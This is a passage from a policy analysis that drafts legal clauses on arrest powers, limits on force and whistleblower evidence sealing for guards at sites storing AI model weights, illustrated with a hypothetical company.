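The law could let an employee who says the device holds evidence of wrongdoing ask a guard to seal it in a numbered bag. The guard would call the Inspectorate, the independent office in the draft oversight clause, which would collect the bag and decide who may see the contents. The employee could go home but could not take usable weights out of the building, and the company could not read or destroy the evidence.

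This would not help an employee who wanted to remain anonymous, but they could contact the Inspectorate from home and say where the evidence is. A whistleblower rarely needs the weights, since test results and emails usually show what a company knew.

### Draft clauses on arrest and force

These clauses would accompany the earlier ones and use the same terms.

1. **Power.** The Secretary may authorize trained guards at a covered site to make arrests without a warrant while on duty there. The guards act under the Secretary's direction, and the Secretary may withdraw the power at any time. The Secretary must publish the rules for using it, along with the Attorney General's approval of them.
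2. **Existing crimes.** Guards may arrest people for theft of trade secrets, economic espionage, computer intrusion, interception of communications, and arson or bombing, if the crime involves the covered site or its covered weights.
3. **New misdemeanors.** A person commits a crime punishable by up to one year in prison by willfully entering a covered site without permission, by knowingly taking a storage device out of the marked rooms against a posted rule, or by assaulting a guard.
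4. **New felonies.** The maximum is five years if the person enters a covered site in order to steal, copy or damage covered weights, and ten years if an assault on a guard causes serious injury. Guards may make arrests for all the crimes in this paragraph and the third.
5. **Grounds.** A guard may arrest a person for a misdemeanor only if the guard sees it happen. For a felony, the guard needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed or is committing it.
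6. **Distance.** Guards may make an arrest on the covered site, or within 500 yards of it if they have kept the person in sight during direct flight from the site. They may not enter a home or force a vehicle to stop. They may follow a vehicle to tell the police where it is.
7. **Handover.** Guards must call the police or the FBI at once and hand the person over as soon as practicable, within two hours at most. If no officer can arrive by then, they must set out for the nearest police station or sheriff's office before the two hours end. They may search the person for weapons and devices, but may ask questions only about an immediate danger.
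8. **Devices.** Guards must seal any device they take from the person and give it to the police or the FBI. Nobody at the company may examine it without a court's permission.
9. **Protest.** Guards may not arrest, search or keep records on anyone for speaking, protesting or taking photographs outside the covered site. Before arresting a peaceful trespasser who has not entered a building, they must order the person to leave and allow time to do so.
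10. **Reports of wrongdoing.** Anyone may ask a guard to seal a device for the Inspectorate. The guard must do so, and the person commits no crime under this section by bringing the device to the guard. The company may not punish anyone for making such a request in good faith.
11. **Ordinary force.** Guards may use force that is reasonable and necessary to make a lawful arrest, remove a trespasser or recover a device.
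12. **Deadly force.** Guards may use deadly force only when they reasonably believe it necessary to stop an imminent threat of death or serious physical injury to someone. They may not use it solely to protect weights or other property, to stop a person from escaping or to disable a vehicle. They must give a warning if feasible, may not fire warning shots, and must get medical help for anyone they injure.
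13. **State law and liability.** The eleventh and twelfth paragraphs replace state law on the use of force by guards on duty under this section. A guard who complies with them commits no state crime and may have a state prosecution moved to federal court. The company must pay for harm from its guards' unlawful arrests and force, even if a contractor employs them.

The last paragraph differs from the NSA and CIA laws, which treat guards who take reasonable action against certain violent crimes as acting within their federal employment, so the government is ordinarily liable for the resulting claims. Ostrander chooses its guards and benefits from their work, so taxpayers should not have to cover claims over that work.

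With these clauses in force, the guard in Santa Clara would not have to guess what is on the engineer's drive before making an arrest. If a sign at the server room bans storage devices and the engineer knowingly carries one past it, the guard can arrest the engineer for that alone. The arrest stays lawful even if the drive turns out to hold only personal photographs, though a sensible prosecutor would drop the case. Ostrander would have to provide lockers for phones, since they also store data and guards could otherwise arrest employees for knowingly carrying them past the sign.

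If the engineer instead hands over the drive and asks for the Inspectorate, the guard seals the drive in a bag and calls the Inspectorate. Ostrander's managers could check their server logs to find out which files the engineer had copied, but they would not be allowed to touch the bag.

In Texas, the twelfth paragraph would take away whatever right the guards now have to shoot a thief at night. Ostrander could keep the Texas rule by not applying for designation, but then its guards would have no federal power to arrest anyone.
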